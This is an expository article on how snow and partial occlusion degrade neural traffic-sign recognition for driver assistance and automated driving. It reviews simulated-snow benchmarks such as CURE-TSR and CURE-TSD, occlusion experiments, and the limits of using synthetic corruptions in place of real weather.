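# Traffic-sign recognition under natural distribution shift: rare snow, covered signs and automated driving

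## What traffic-sign recognition does, and what distribution shift means

Traffic-sign recognition lets a vehicle's computer find traffic signs in camera images (detection) and identify the type of each one (classification). It reached production cars around 2008, when it read round European speed-limit signs and showed the number on the dashboard. Driver-assistance systems still use it that way, and automated vehicles use it as one input for setting their speed. Current systems rely mostly on neural networks trained on large collections of labelled road images.

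Those images come from particular places and seasons, and the networks tend to make more errors on roads that look different. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the data a network receives in use a distribution shift. A natural distribution shift arises without anyone trying to cause errors. Snow in a region where it seldom falls is an unusually clear example, because the signs and traffic rules stay the same and only the images change.

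### From camera frame to driving decision

A speed-limit sign 200 m ahead of a car may fill only about 10 by 10 pixels of the camera image, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at the chip company Qualcomm. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the camera is still the main sensor because signs are small and depend on colour and fine symbols. Other sensors mainly support it. The most useful of these is lidar, which measures distance and reflected brightness with laser pulses. Signs have a retroreflective coating that sends the pulses straight back, so they stand out even in darkness. The Qualcomm system merges these bright reflections with the camera image before it looks for signs.

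Detection puts a box around the sign, and classification names what is inside the box. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) already described this division, with one step picking out candidate regions by shape or colour and the next identifying the sign or rejecting the region. Neural networks have since replaced most of the hand-written rules, but the two steps remain. Many benchmarks test only classification, on images already cropped to the sign, so their scores don't count signs that a detector would miss. One such benchmark is TS-1M, a collection of over a million sign images in 454 categories, presented in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026). On crops under 30 by 30 pixels, the best model classified 93.1% correctly, and every model did worse than on the full test set.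 A car will therefore often detect a sign well before it can classify it reliably.

The car has many chances to detect a sign, because the sign appears in frame after frame as the car approaches. Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames, which is difficult because a sign's size and position in the image change faster and faster over the last tens of metres. On a deliberately difficult set of drives, Lazar and colleagues found that their single-frame detector caught 73% of the annotated sign appearances and that 66% of its boxes were correct. Tracking raised these figures to 74% and 71%, so it mostly reduced false alarms. Over whole drives, the same group reports an object miss ratio (the share of annotated signs that the system never detects during a drive past them) of 0.49%. The two results come from different selections of data and measure different things, but at least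 part of the gap arises because a sign missed in one frame is usually detected in another.

Some systems also require the frames to agree. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads temporary speed limits at roadworks. For ordinary printed signs, it accepts a number only after tracking the sign for at least 15 frames and getting the same reading in at least 80% of them. The hardware processes about 15 frames a second, so this takes about a second, during which the car travels 30 m at the speed assumed here. In 35 minutes of test driving, the system never reported a wrong number, but it reported only 54% of the limits it should have. The strict rule probably contributed to both results.

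Not every sign that the software reads applies to the car. Lazar and colleagues also label each tracked sign by how much of it is hidden (in steps of a quarter), whether its face is readable, and whether it is relevant. To judge relevance, they compare the sign's position with the lane geometry in a stored map and ignore signs more than 100 m away. At 30 m/s, a car has about 3.3 seconds to respond before it reaches a sign 100 m away.

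The stored map may also contain the speed limit itself. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes how the map can then supply the limit when another vehicle hides the sign, while the camera supplies temporary limits that the map lacks. But both sources can be wrong at once. Bargeton and colleagues describe a car that has just left a road with a limit of 80 for an exit lane with a limit of 50. A small error in the satellite position places the car on the main road in the map, and the camera detects the main road's sign to the left of the exit lane. Both sources then give 80, so no weighting of them can produce 50. The researchers' prototype got the right answer by adding a camera-based check for lane changes as a third source, along with a rule that a car on an exit lane should accept only decreases in the limit.

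The map is not always independent of sign recognition. In crowdsourced mapping, vehicles report the signs they detect, and software merges the reports into a shared map. In the simulation in *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026), for example, software matches detections within 2 m of each other across frames and averages their positions. A map that vehicles built in July is still useful in January, when snow may hide the sign.

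In the last step, the driving software uses the speed limit to alert a human driver or to cap the car's own speed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, stress that an error in one component need not change what the vehicle does. Missing a 50 sign has no effect if the map already has that limit, but if the sign is temporary and no map contains it, the car continues at its old speed.

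### Three ways for the data to change

If x is a camera image of a sign and y is its correct label, two quantities describe a set of data. The first, p(x), is how often each kind of image occurs, and the second, p(y|x), is the probability that y is the correct label given x. The training distribution is this pair for the images the engineers collected, and the deployment distribution is the pair for images from the roads where the vehicle drives.

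Engineers usually measure a classifier by its accuracy on images held back from training. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) points out that people typically assume these images come from the same distribution as the training images. The measured accuracy is informative about similar images, but if all the images date from summer, it may not hold in January.

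Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the ways the two distributions can differ. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, pictures of a stop sign in snowfall rarely occur in the training data, but the correct label is still "stop".

In a label shift, the frequency of each type of sign, p(y), changes while its appearance stays the same. For example, the sign that requires snow chains is common on the road up to an alpine pass but almost absent from a lowland city, so a network trained in the city has few examples to learn it from. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this kind of shift with a new class, which one can treat as the extreme case where the frequency rises from zero.

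In a concept shift, the images stay the same but the correct label changes. A disc with a red ring and the number 50 means 50 km/h in France and 50 mph (about 80 km/h) in Britain. If the label is the legal speed, p(y|x) differs between the two countries. If the label is just "disc with 50", there is no shift, and the difference matters only later, when the software converts the number into a speed.

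The boundaries between types of shift are less clear than the definitions suggest. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)p(y), so a change in how often signs occur also changes the best guess about an ambiguous image. In a hypothetical case, a blurred sign fits "60" and "80" equally well. The probability that "60" is right is 80% where 60 signs are four times as common as 80 signs, but 50% for the same image where the two are equally common. Snow produces such ambiguous images. A sign completely covered by a white crust still has a legally correct label, but the image no longer determines it. A recognizer then has to rely on the sign's outline, the map and the local frequencies of signs.

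Real comparisons tend to mix the kinds of shift. Lazar and colleagues trained their detector on a public dataset from 14 European countries and scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the signs with tight boxes and few false alarms. It scored 0.55 on test images from that dataset and 0.38 on their own recordings from more than 60 countries. Both datasets used the same sensor configuration, so the drop comes from the data and not from a different camera. After further training on the new recordings, the detector scored 0.65 on them. This is good evidence that the shift lowered the score and that training on the right kind of data removed most of the loss. It does not show how much of the drop was due to weather, scenery or foreign sign designs.

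### Natural shift, simulated disturbance and deliberate attack

Researchers can test how a network handles snow by waiting for real snow or by adding snow to clear images by computer. Li and colleagues built a toolbox for the second approach, intended for driving datasets in general, because real cases are difficult to collect and expensive to label. They classify the resulting images as natural distribution shift, together with real snow, rain and fog. It seems better to keep synthetic and real conditions separate. A snow filter reproduces its designer's idea of how snow changes an image, so passing the test shows only that a network can handle that version of snow. However, synthetic snow lets researchers compare the same sign with and without the disturbance and increase its strength step by step, which they can't do with real snow.

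A deliberate attack differs from natural distribution shift. In the standard formulation, which Modas sets out, the attacker looks for a change δ to the image that makes the network's error as large as possible while keeping the size of δ below a small limit ε. On the road, the change may be stickers on a stop sign. Such searches are very effective. In one test by Li and colleagues, an attack on a detector of vehicles and other road objects cut its average precision from 29.8 to 3.9 on a scale of 100.

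An attacker searches for an image close to the original that defeats the network, while weather changes images without any such search. A successful attack shows that such an image exists, but not how often a car would meet one by chance, which is the main thing one wants to know about natural shift. A network could resist attacks badly and snow fairly well, or the reverse, so results about one are weak evidence about the other.

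### What snow does to the image

"Snow" covers at least four different changes to what the camera records, and they interfere with different parts of the chain.

Falling snow puts bright specks and streaks between the camera and the sign and lowers the contrast of everything behind them. There are more flakes in front of distant signs, so those should be hardest to recognize, and the car loses some of its early warning. Because the flakes move, the next frame shows different parts of the sign, and combining frames can recover much of what a single frame lacks.

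**Snow on the sign.** Wind-driven wet snow can stick to the face of a sign. This causes partial occlusion, which means that something hides part of the sign from the camera. Unlike falling flakes, stuck snow hides the same part in every frame, so combining frames doesn't help and may do harm. If snow covers the left edge of the 8 in "80", the digit looks like a 3, and the system can read 30 in fifteen consecutive frames. A consistency rule like the one in the roadworks system would accept that reading. Snow over the reflective coating would presumably weaken the lidar signal as well.

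**Snow on the lens or windscreen** stays in one place in the image while the sign moves across it, so a sign may vanish for part of the approach and then reappear. The same patch affects every sign on the journey until a wiper or heater removes it. The effect resembles a camera fault, and Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images among the causes of covariate shift.

**A changed background.** After the storm the air is clear and the sign may be clean, but the verge, trees and roofs are white. A pale sign stands out less against them, and a camera that adjusts its exposure to bright ground will make the sign look darker. The white background may also affect the classifier directly. Modas notes that image classifiers tend to rely on the background, so a fish pictured on grass can be classified as a rabbit. Experiments are needed to show how much a sign classifier relies on green verges.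 Snow on the road also hides lane markings, which prevents the lane-change check that the car on the exit lane relied on.

A photograph from a real snowfall may contain all four at once, while a filter that draws white specks on a clear image reproduces only one.

### Why a good average hides the problem

Consider an invented model that classifies 99% of clear images correctly and 70% of snowy ones. If a share s of the images is snowy, its overall accuracy is

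0.99(1 − s) + 0.70s = 0.99 − 0.29s.

The same model scores 98.97% in a region where 1 image in 1,000 is snowy and 93.2% in a region where 1 in 5 is. On a day when every image is snowy, it scores 70% in either region. The scores differ only because the share of snowy images differs.

In the first region, the overall score could not reliably distinguish a model that gets 70% of snowy images right from one that gets them all wrong. The second model would score 98.90%, only 0.07 percentage points lower than the first. On a test set of 10,000 images, chance alone moves a score near 99% by about 0.1 points.

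Errors caused by snow are also concentrated in time, which the average does not show. If the cameras record at a steady rate, 1 image in 1,000 amounts to just under nine hours of snow a year, perhaps all in a single day. During those hours, the model misreads 30% of the signs instead of 1% in every car in the region that runs the same software.

"Rare snow" therefore has two meanings, which call for different remedies. The first is that a model has few snowy examples to learn from. Hodge and colleagues describe the general problem as sampling bias, in which some conditions are too expensive, too dangerous or too infrequent to collect enough examples. If 1 in 1,000 images showed snow, a training set with the million images and 454 categories of TS-1M would contain about 1,000 snowy images, or a little over two per category. Engineers can make up some of the shortfall with images from snowier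 countries, but those will show other countries' signs, so the combination of local sign and snow may still be missing.

The rarity of snow also means there are few chances to notice the failure. A random test set of 1,000 images from the first region has a 37% chance of containing no snow. A set of 10,000 would contain about ten snowy images, and the invented model would get seven of them right, give or take one or two. If all ten came from the same afternoon, they would provide less evidence than ten independent trials. Ordinary driving does not reveal the failure by itself, because a detector that misses a sign produces no box and no warning. The error stays out of the vehicle's records unless a person, a map or another sensor supplies the missed sign.

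## Experiments with simulated snow

An ordinary test set contains too few snowy images to measure how snow affects a model's accuracy, so researchers often make their own snowy images. They take clear images of signs with known labels, use software to add snow at several strengths, and run the same model on every version. The sign, the camera and the road stay the same while the snow gets thicker. Each strength is called a severity level, and a plot of accuracy against level is called a severity curve.

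Suppose x is a clear image with the correct label y, and r_k(x) is the same image with snow at level k, where level 0 is the clear image. If f is the model, its accuracy A(k) is the share of test images for which f(r_k(x)) = y, and the loss caused by snow at level k is A(0) − A(k). Both accuracies are measured on the same signs, whereas in a comparison of a January drive with a July drive, accuracy might also differ because the January signs were smaller or further away.

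The design is common well beyond traffic signs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), for example, describes ImageNet-C, an image-classification test with 15 kinds of disturbance, each at five levels of severity. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology had already built a traffic-sign test of the same form.

### CURE-TSR and CURE-TSD

The group released two linked datasets in 2017. CURE-TSD contains video for testing detection, and CURE-TSR contains signs cropped from that video for testing classification. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the group made the video. They cut four recorded drives from an existing Belgian dataset into 49 clips of 300 frames and labelled 14 types of sign in every frame. They used a game engine to make another 49 clips of a virtual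 city. They then applied twelve disturbances at five levels each, including snow, rain, haze, blur, a dirty lens and video compression errors, though they added haze only to the real clips. The result is 5,733 clips with about 1.7 million frames and 2.2 million labelled sign appearances. Most of these frames are processed copies of the same material, since the real part has only 14,700 distinct frames.

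Snow was the only one of the twelve disturbances in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) that the researchers did not find in any of the earlier traffic-sign datasets they inspected. They simulated it in the video-effects program Adobe After Effects, using a glow filter to tint the frame white and a snowfall generator to draw the flakes. The generator's particle setting rose from 10,000 to 140,000 over several stacked layers. The researchers chose the severity levels by eye. At level 1 a person sees the signs as well as without the snow, at level 3 small and distant signs are difficult to see, and at level 5 they are nearly invisible.

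In the classification study, *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) trained seven classifiers on 7,292 clear crops from the real clips. Six were standard statistical classifiers that used grey values, colours or edge directions, and the seventh was a small neural network. None was trained on snow. The test used 3,334 crops at every level of every disturbance, about 200,000 images in all.

The accuracy curves had quite different shapes. In rain, the neural network and the methods based on colours or edge directions lost more accuracy between the clear images and level 1 than at any later step, because even the lightest rendered rain covered a significant part of the sign. Haze hardly affected the neural network but steadily lowered the accuracy of the edge-based methods. With a dirty lens, accuracy did not always fall as the level rose, since each level used a new pattern of dirt that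 might miss the sign. Severe blur reduced every method's accuracy by at least 27%. In snow, all seven methods had similar accuracy at the highest level, which suggests that what remained of the image limited accuracy more than the choice of classifier did.

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on 19,610 clear crops from CURE-TSR. One network also trained on copies of the clear images with tiny changes designed to mislead it, but saw no snow during training. It classified 96.6% of signs correctly at snow level 2 and fewer than 70% at level 5. A network trained only on clear images also fell below 70% at snow level 5, and to 57.9% in the heaviest rain. Most of the loss in snow therefore came at the higher levels.

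The same study measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For the network trained on misleading copies, the average gap was 4.7 percentage points at snow level 2 and more than 30 at level 5. If the whole gap at level 5 was overconfidence, the network's average confidence was close to 100% while more than 30% of its answers were wrong.

The detection study began as a 2017 student competition with 19 teams. The four leading algorithms all used neural networks. The winning algorithm found 32% of the signs in the test videos (its recall), and 55% of the signs it reported were correct (its precision). At the severe levels, the four algorithms' precision and recall fell by an average of 17 and 28 percentage points, respectively.

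The training videos already contained every disturbance, and the winning team trained a separate network to locate signs under each one. The video results therefore show how much harder signs are to find in rendered snow for systems that have been trained on it. They are less informative about distribution shift than the classification results, which came from models that had not been trained on snow.

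### Where "20 to 60 percent" comes from

In a short notice about the dataset, McLaughlin, in *Detecting Objects in Difficult Conditions*, writes that the simulated conditions can reduce the performance of detection algorithms by 20 to 60 percent. The notice mentions nearly 3,000 videos and 650,000 signs, which matches the real clips of CURE-TSD that Temel, Chen and AlRegib analysed. Their paper contains four figures for the average loss at level 5:

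- 20% in precision
- 65% in recall
- 38% and 61% in two scores that combine precision and recall, the former giving more weight to precision and the latter to recall.

These are presumably the source of the range, which would then run from the most lenient way of scoring to one of the harshest.

Each figure is a loss relative to the score on the clear clips, averaged over the competition's two best algorithms and all twelve disturbances. Snow is only one of the twelve, and compression errors and overexposure did the most damage. On clear clips the two algorithms found only 18% of the signs on average, so a loss of 65% takes them to about 6%, a drop of 12 percentage points.

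Temel and colleagues report that average recall fell from 0.18 to 0.05 in snow, and precision from 0.50 to 0.44. The average loss across all four scores was 48%, compared with 74.5% in rain. One of the two algorithms went from finding 29% of the signs to finding 4%, while the other went from 7% to 6%. The second can hardly be called robust to snow, since it missed 93% of the signs in clear weather. The low scores may be partly due to a strict rule for counting a detection, which required the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes to be at least half of their combined area.

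### Later tests on rendered snow

Detectors soon improved on those scores. *DFR-TSD* (Ahmed, Kamal and Hasan, 2020) describes a system that found 80.2% of the signs in CURE-TSD's clear clips. The system first identifies the disturbance, then restores the image with a network trained for that disturbance, and then looks for signs. The table shows its recall at each level beside the losses from the 2019 study.

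| Disturbance | Temel and colleagues: recall lost, relative to clear clips | Ahmed and colleagues: recall at level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 72% | 81.3% | 72.7% | 44.7% |
| Rain | 87% | 77.4% | 72.3% | 63.8% |
| Haze | 79% | 59.0% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| Dirty lens | 71% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 75.7% |
| Lens blur | 45% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

In the newer system, light snow had no visible effect, and almost half of the total loss came between levels 4 and 5. Precision fell only from 93.8% at level 1 to 89.8% at level 5, so the rendered snow caused the system to miss signs far more than to report wrong ones.

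Across the clear clips and all five disturbances, the complete system found 70.7% of the signs, while the same detector without restoration found 34.8%. A detector without restoration would presumably have a much worse snow curve than the one in the table.

The two studies also differ on which weather is worse. Rain reduced performance more than snow in the 2019 results and in the classification tests by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, but level-5 snow was the worst condition in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. Differences between the algorithms can explain some of this. The comparison is also unreliable because the researchers tuned the levels of each disturbance separately and by eye, so level-5 snow and level-5 rain are not on a common scale. Which one appears worse therefore depends on how thickly the researchers drew each.

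*Traffic Sign Detection Related to Weather Variations* (2026) applies the same approach to YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The study added rain or snow, together with motion blur, lens distortion and reduced visibility, to real video recorded in clear weather. Detection declined markedly in both rain and snow, but less for high-contrast signs with a distinctive outline than for signs with fine details or weak colour contrast.

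If that pattern holds generally, it is a problem for reading speed limits. Speed-limit signs in a country usually share one outline, and only the digits distinguish 30 from 80, so a system might still detect a speed-limit sign after snow has made the number unreadable. The study does not test this directly because it measures detection. It also added several effects at once, so its results cannot show how much of the decline came from the flakes and how much from other effects, such as motion blur.

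### What a severity curve can establish

This design isolates the effect of the added snow. If a model reads a sign correctly in the clear frame and misreads it in the same frame with snow added, the snow caused the error. A steady fall in accuracy from one snow level to the next is further evidence. With 3,334 test crops and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points if the crops were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the crops come from only about fifteen test clips and show the same signs in frame after frame.

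At the upper levels, the curve combines two kinds of loss. A model may fail because it was never trained on snow, or because the snow has removed the information that distinguishes one sign from another. Training can correct only the first. In the experiments by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, networks trained on artificial snow still reached only about 76% at level 5, so a good part of the loss at that level probably reflects missing information. The middle levels are more interesting for studying distribution shift, because a person can still read most of the signs there.

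**Nobody has matched the snow levels in CURE-TSD to a snowfall rate or a visibility distance.** Without that match, we don't know what share of a winter's images resemble each level. To estimate how a system would do over a winter, we would need to multiply A(k) by the share for each level k and add up the products. The result depends heavily on the shares. With the figures from Ahmed and colleagues, recall is about 80% for a winter divided equally between levels 1 and 2, and about 53% for one divided equally between levels 4 and 5.

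Simulated snow can in principle be specified in physical units. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a test for driving models, sets the snow in its lidar data by snowfall rate, but for camera images it uses severity levels 1, 3 and 5 of a software library. Both scales are labelled easy, mid and hard, but nothing guarantees that a "hard" camera image and a "hard" lidar scan represent the same weather.

Another approach is to compare the rendered images with photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, selected two measurable features that distinguish real snowy pictures from clear ones, and required every level of its artificial snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentile of the real pictures on the corresponding feature. This prevents absurdly heavy snow, but the paper notes that it checks only selected features of appearance and does not show that the test results carry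 over to real weather.

**Rendered snow is mostly falling snow.** The snow in CURE-TSD consists of flakes and a white tint. The published settings include nothing that attaches snow to the face of a sign and keeps it there as the car approaches, although Temel, Chen and AlRegib mention "piled up snow" that hides regions of the image, and at level 5 the signs lose nearly all their shape and colour. Snow cover is a separate problem, which other researchers have approached by hiding part of the sign. Real snowfall also obscures distant signs more than near ones, but the published snow settings include no adjustment for distance, whereas the researchers placed the haze by hand to give it depth.

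*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a more elaborate recipe that adds flakes, removes most of the colour, shifts the rest towards blue and overexposes bright areas to imitate snow lying on surfaces. This would change the background of a sign, which the CURE-TSD recipe only tints. A dark digit on a pale sign would still be largely legible, whereas a real crust of snow can hide it completely.

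### Does simulated snow predict real snow?

Temel and colleagues compared detection scores on the real Belgian clips with scores on the game-engine clips across the disturbances. They found an average rank correlation of 0.915 for recall and 0.781 for precision, and concluded that simulator tests can predict reliability in similar real scenes. However, the same software generated the snow in both sets of clips. The correlation therefore supports using a virtual city in place of a Belgian one, but does not show whether simulated snow can replace real snow.

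In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on a related task, semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or traffic sign. They took many networks trained on the same clear-weather street images and scored each one twice, once on clear images with ImageNet-C's artificial snow added at level 3 and once on photographs of real snowy roads. Across the networks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.867, where 1 would mean that they lie exactly on a rising straight line.

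General network quality seems unlikely to explain the agreement between artificial and real snow, because it should have produced more agreement in the other conditions too. The correlation was 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for artificial brightness changes against real night scenes. The artificial snow looked clearly different from real snow to people, yet it ranked the networks well, so visual realism may be a poor guide to whether a simulation is useful. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, strong for snow and weak for fog and brightness, but it is not independent confirmation because it uses the same real photographs and artificial disturbances.

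A high correlation helps an engineer choose between networks, but it does not measure how well the chosen one will do. If three networks score 80, 70 and 60 on artificial snow and 40, 35 and 30 on real snow, the correlation is 1, yet every score on artificial snow is twice the score on real snow. Traffic signs also fill only a small part of a street scene, and the segmentation score averages over all classes, so a network could rank well while reading signs badly.

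There appears to be no published test of this kind for traffic signs. It would need to score a range of sign recognizers on both rendered snow and photographs of the same types of sign in real snow. The CURE-TSR and CURE-TSD curves reliably show how a particular kind of rendered snow affects a model, but using them to predict performance in real snow relies, for now, on an analogy with segmentation.

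## Experiments that use partial occlusion to stand in for snow

Rendered snow is mostly falling snow, so tests that use it don't show what happens when snow sticks to the sign. Where snow is rare, researchers might wait all winter to photograph snow-covered signs, and they could not choose how much of each sign the snow covered. It is far easier to hide part of a sign in a clear photograph with software. As with rendered snow, researchers can then test the same sign at several levels, from 10% covered to 70% or more.

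Most people who run partial-occlusion experiments have branches, parked lorries or graffiti in mind. Their results apply to snow only to the extent that a pasted patch causes the same errors as snow.

### The masking formula

The basic operation is

x' = m*x + (1 − m)*s

where x is the clear image, x' is the covered one, and s is the covering colour (or a picture of the covering object). The mask m holds one number for every pixel, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where m is 1, the original pixel stays. Where m is 0, the covering colour replaces it. The covered share is the average of 1 − m over the pixels of the sign.

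Values of m between 0 and 1 describe a translucent cover. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a dark digit is 40, the pale field around it is 220, and the snow is 230. With m = 0.5, the digit becomes 135 and the field 225, so the contrast falls from 180 to 90. In general, the difference between two pixels with the same m and s is multiplied by m. A thin film of snow therefore makes a digit fainter without erasing it. Most experiments use only the values 0 and 1.

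### Photographs of partly covered signs

In *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) tested networks on signs with real and pasted cover. Volunteers took 5,746 photographs of 26 types of sign on city streets. Branches, billboards or other objects partly hid some of the signs. The three most common types made up 51.5% of the images and the ten rarest 4.4%, so the researchers kept 12 types and added images from a public dataset. Only one of the 12 was a speed limit (40), so the experiments did not test whether the networks could distinguish one number from another.

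YOLO11x, from the same family of detectors as YOLOv8, was first trained on 11,000 images of fully visible signs. It got 95% of fully visible signs right and 64% of partly covered ones. It did particularly badly when more than about 50 to 60% of the sign was hidden, though this is a rough observation, not a measured threshold, because the paper doesn't report accuracy by the share covered. Two other standard networks, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet, were also trained only on fully visible signs and scored 56.25% and 52.08% on covered ones. Those percentages would match 27 and 25 correct out of just 48 photographs. If the test was that small, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between the two networks could easily be due to chance.

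Next, the researchers pasted squares, stripes and other shapes onto images of clear signs, trained YOLO11x and a network of their own on the altered images, and tested both on real photographs of covered signs. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 82%. They did not report which network or shapes produced each score, so it is unclear whether training with pasted shapes improved on YOLO11x's earlier 64%. They concluded that training sets need real photographs of covered signs.

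*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019), an older study of people and networks, also concluded that a model that handles plain masks may still fail when real objects block the view. The problem may be the use of squares and stripes more than simulation itself. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that training on realistically simulated damage helped models recognize signs with real damage.

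The best-known figure from Gimaletdinova and colleagues is the 96% accuracy that their own network reached after training on the collected dataset. VGG16, a larger standard network, reached 99%. They present both figures as accuracy on partly covered signs but don't state how many of the test images showed covered signs. If half the test images were clear and the network got 99% of those right, then 96% overall means 93% on covered signs. If nine in ten were clear, it means 69%. They also don't explain how they kept photographs of the same physical sign from appearing in both the training and test sets. The test is easier for a network trained on photographs of the same sign behind the same branch.

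### Lost information and unfamiliarity

The fall from 95% to 64%, like the losses in heavy rendered snow, may combine lost information with unfamiliarity. A second model can separate the two. In an invented example, a model trained on clear signs gets 99% of clear signs right and 60% of half-covered ones. Another model, trained on half-covered signs, gets 85% of the same half-covered signs right. The first model's loss then splits as

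99 − 60 = (85 − 60) + (99 − 85) = 25 + 14.

The 25 points come from unfamiliarity, because the second model recovered them from the same images. Lost information accounts for at most 14 points. It could account for fewer, because a better model might get more than 85% right, and that gain would also count as unfamiliarity.

Dineley, Natalia and Sudirman (2024), in *Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning*, pasted pictures of natural objects over 11 classes of German speed-limit sign. They used seven levels of coverage, from 1–10% to 61–70%, and compared networks trained on the original images with networks trained on covered ones. At the heaviest level, training on covered signs improved the accuracy of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, by 17%. At the lightest level, it reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy by about 2% and that of two other networks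 by around 15%.

The 17% is an uncertain measure of unfamiliarity. The covered training set had 5,786 images and the original had 845, so some of the gain may come from larger and more varied training data. The same ten covering pictures also appeared in both training and testing. Dineley and colleagues warn that a network might learn to associate a covering picture with a type of sign. It could also learn to ignore those ten pictures without learning to ignore snow. The covered share is approximate too, because the researchers measured it against the rectangular box around the sign, and a round sign fills only 79% of its box.

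Human accuracy gives another estimate of how much information remains when an object is partly hidden. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) asked 20 volunteers to name objects, many of them animals, in photographs where other things physically blocked the view. The volunteers' accuracy was 94.7% with nothing hidden and 80.0% with more than half the object hidden, a loss of 14.7 points. The best network fell from 94.0% to 77.2%, a loss of 16.8 points, although its final training used only unobstructed objects. If people do nearly as well as the remaining information allows, unfamiliarity with blocked views explains only about 2 points of the network's loss.

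That share is much smaller than in the invented example, but it may not hold for signs. The networks had first learned from a very large general collection of photographs, which must contain many half-hidden objects. A tiger also has stripes all over, so almost any visible part identifies it, whereas two speed-limit signs can differ only in an area of a few square centimetres.

When snow makes an 80 sign look like a 30, no model can tell from the image alone which sign is underneath. The best it can do is predict the more common sign, which gives an accuracy equal to the largest value of p(y|x'). In the test set of Dineley and colleagues, 80 signs outnumber 30 signs by 520 to 140 at each level of cover, so always answering "80" would be right 79% of the time. However, it would misread every 30 sign as an 80, which is more dangerous than the reverse. If snow covers the whole first digit and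 leaves only the zero, seven limits from 20 to 80 remain possible. The most common of these in the test set is 60, and always answering "60" would be right 34% of the time. More training cannot raise either figure, though a map or an earlier sign may provide the speed limit.

The strip over the edge of the 8 may cover only a few per cent of the plate, while a stop sign with most of its face covered may still show its eight corners. The covered percentage is therefore a poor measure of lost information, and a threshold of 50 or 60% from a dataset with only one speed limit shouldn't be applied to reading numbers.

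Lazar and colleagues label how much of each sign is hidden and use the label to exclude signs whose defining features are not visible, so that their detection benchmark measures only the algorithm. That makes sense for developers comparing detectors, but the excluded signs are the ones that matter to a driver in a snowstorm. The score on such a benchmark could stay almost the same even if snow covered half the signs in a city.

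### Where the cover lies and how it is broken up

The effect of covering a sign can depend heavily on which part is covered, even when the covered area is the same size. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) covered 30 British signs with a rectangle that was either placed at random or grown from the bottom edge. They left between 100% and 10% of each sign visible and asked four systems built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, to explain the sign. A language model then scored the explanations from 0 to 10. Scores fell more slowly when the cover grew from the bottom, because the text and symbols that identify a sign tend to be in its upper part. With the randomly placed rectangle, most of the drop in scores occurred between 100% and 50% visibility.

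Covering a sign from the bottom up resembles a bank of ploughed snow in front of a low sign. Wind-blown wet snow can stick anywhere on a sign, so a randomly placed rectangle is probably a better comparison for it, and a test that only covers signs from below would be too easy.

Noe and colleagues also applied a stricter check of whether each explanation meant the same as a reference written by two of the researchers. With the sign fully visible, it rejected 21.7% of the explanations that had scored above 7. With 30% or less visible, it rejected 54 to 63%, so most plausible explanations of heavily covered signs were wrong by this standard. However, only 37 to 66 explanations scored above 7 at each of these levels, and the check was stricter than ordinary readers would be.

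The pattern of the cover matters as well. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, laid grey masks over pictures of 18 kinds of military vehicle and raised the covered share from 0 to 100% in steps of 5. They tested networks of the CLIP type, which learn by matching pictures with text. Their robustness score is, in essence, a network's average accuracy over all the steps divided by its accuracy with nothing covered. For one such network the scores were:

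| Pattern of the grey mask | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Dots 1 to 3 pixels wide ("snow") | 60.4% |
| Thin streaks ("rain") | 62.2% |
| Square blocks on a grid | 76.7% |
| One edge sliding across the image | 78.8% |
| Six vertical bars | 81.1% |

With about 80% of the image covered, the bars had cost the network 21.6 percentage points of accuracy and the streaks 60.2.

Kassaw and colleagues found a similar effect with fine grids and slanting lines. At the highest level of cover, the gap between people and their best network was about 9 points wider for these patterns than for solid boxes. They suspect this happens because the network first cuts the image into small patches, in this case typically 4 by 4 pixels, and summarizes each patch before comparing them. If a random 25% of the pixels are covered, the chance that all 16 pixels of a patch are clean is 0.75 to the power of 16, or about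 1%. A solid block covering the same area leaves nearly 75% of the patches untouched.

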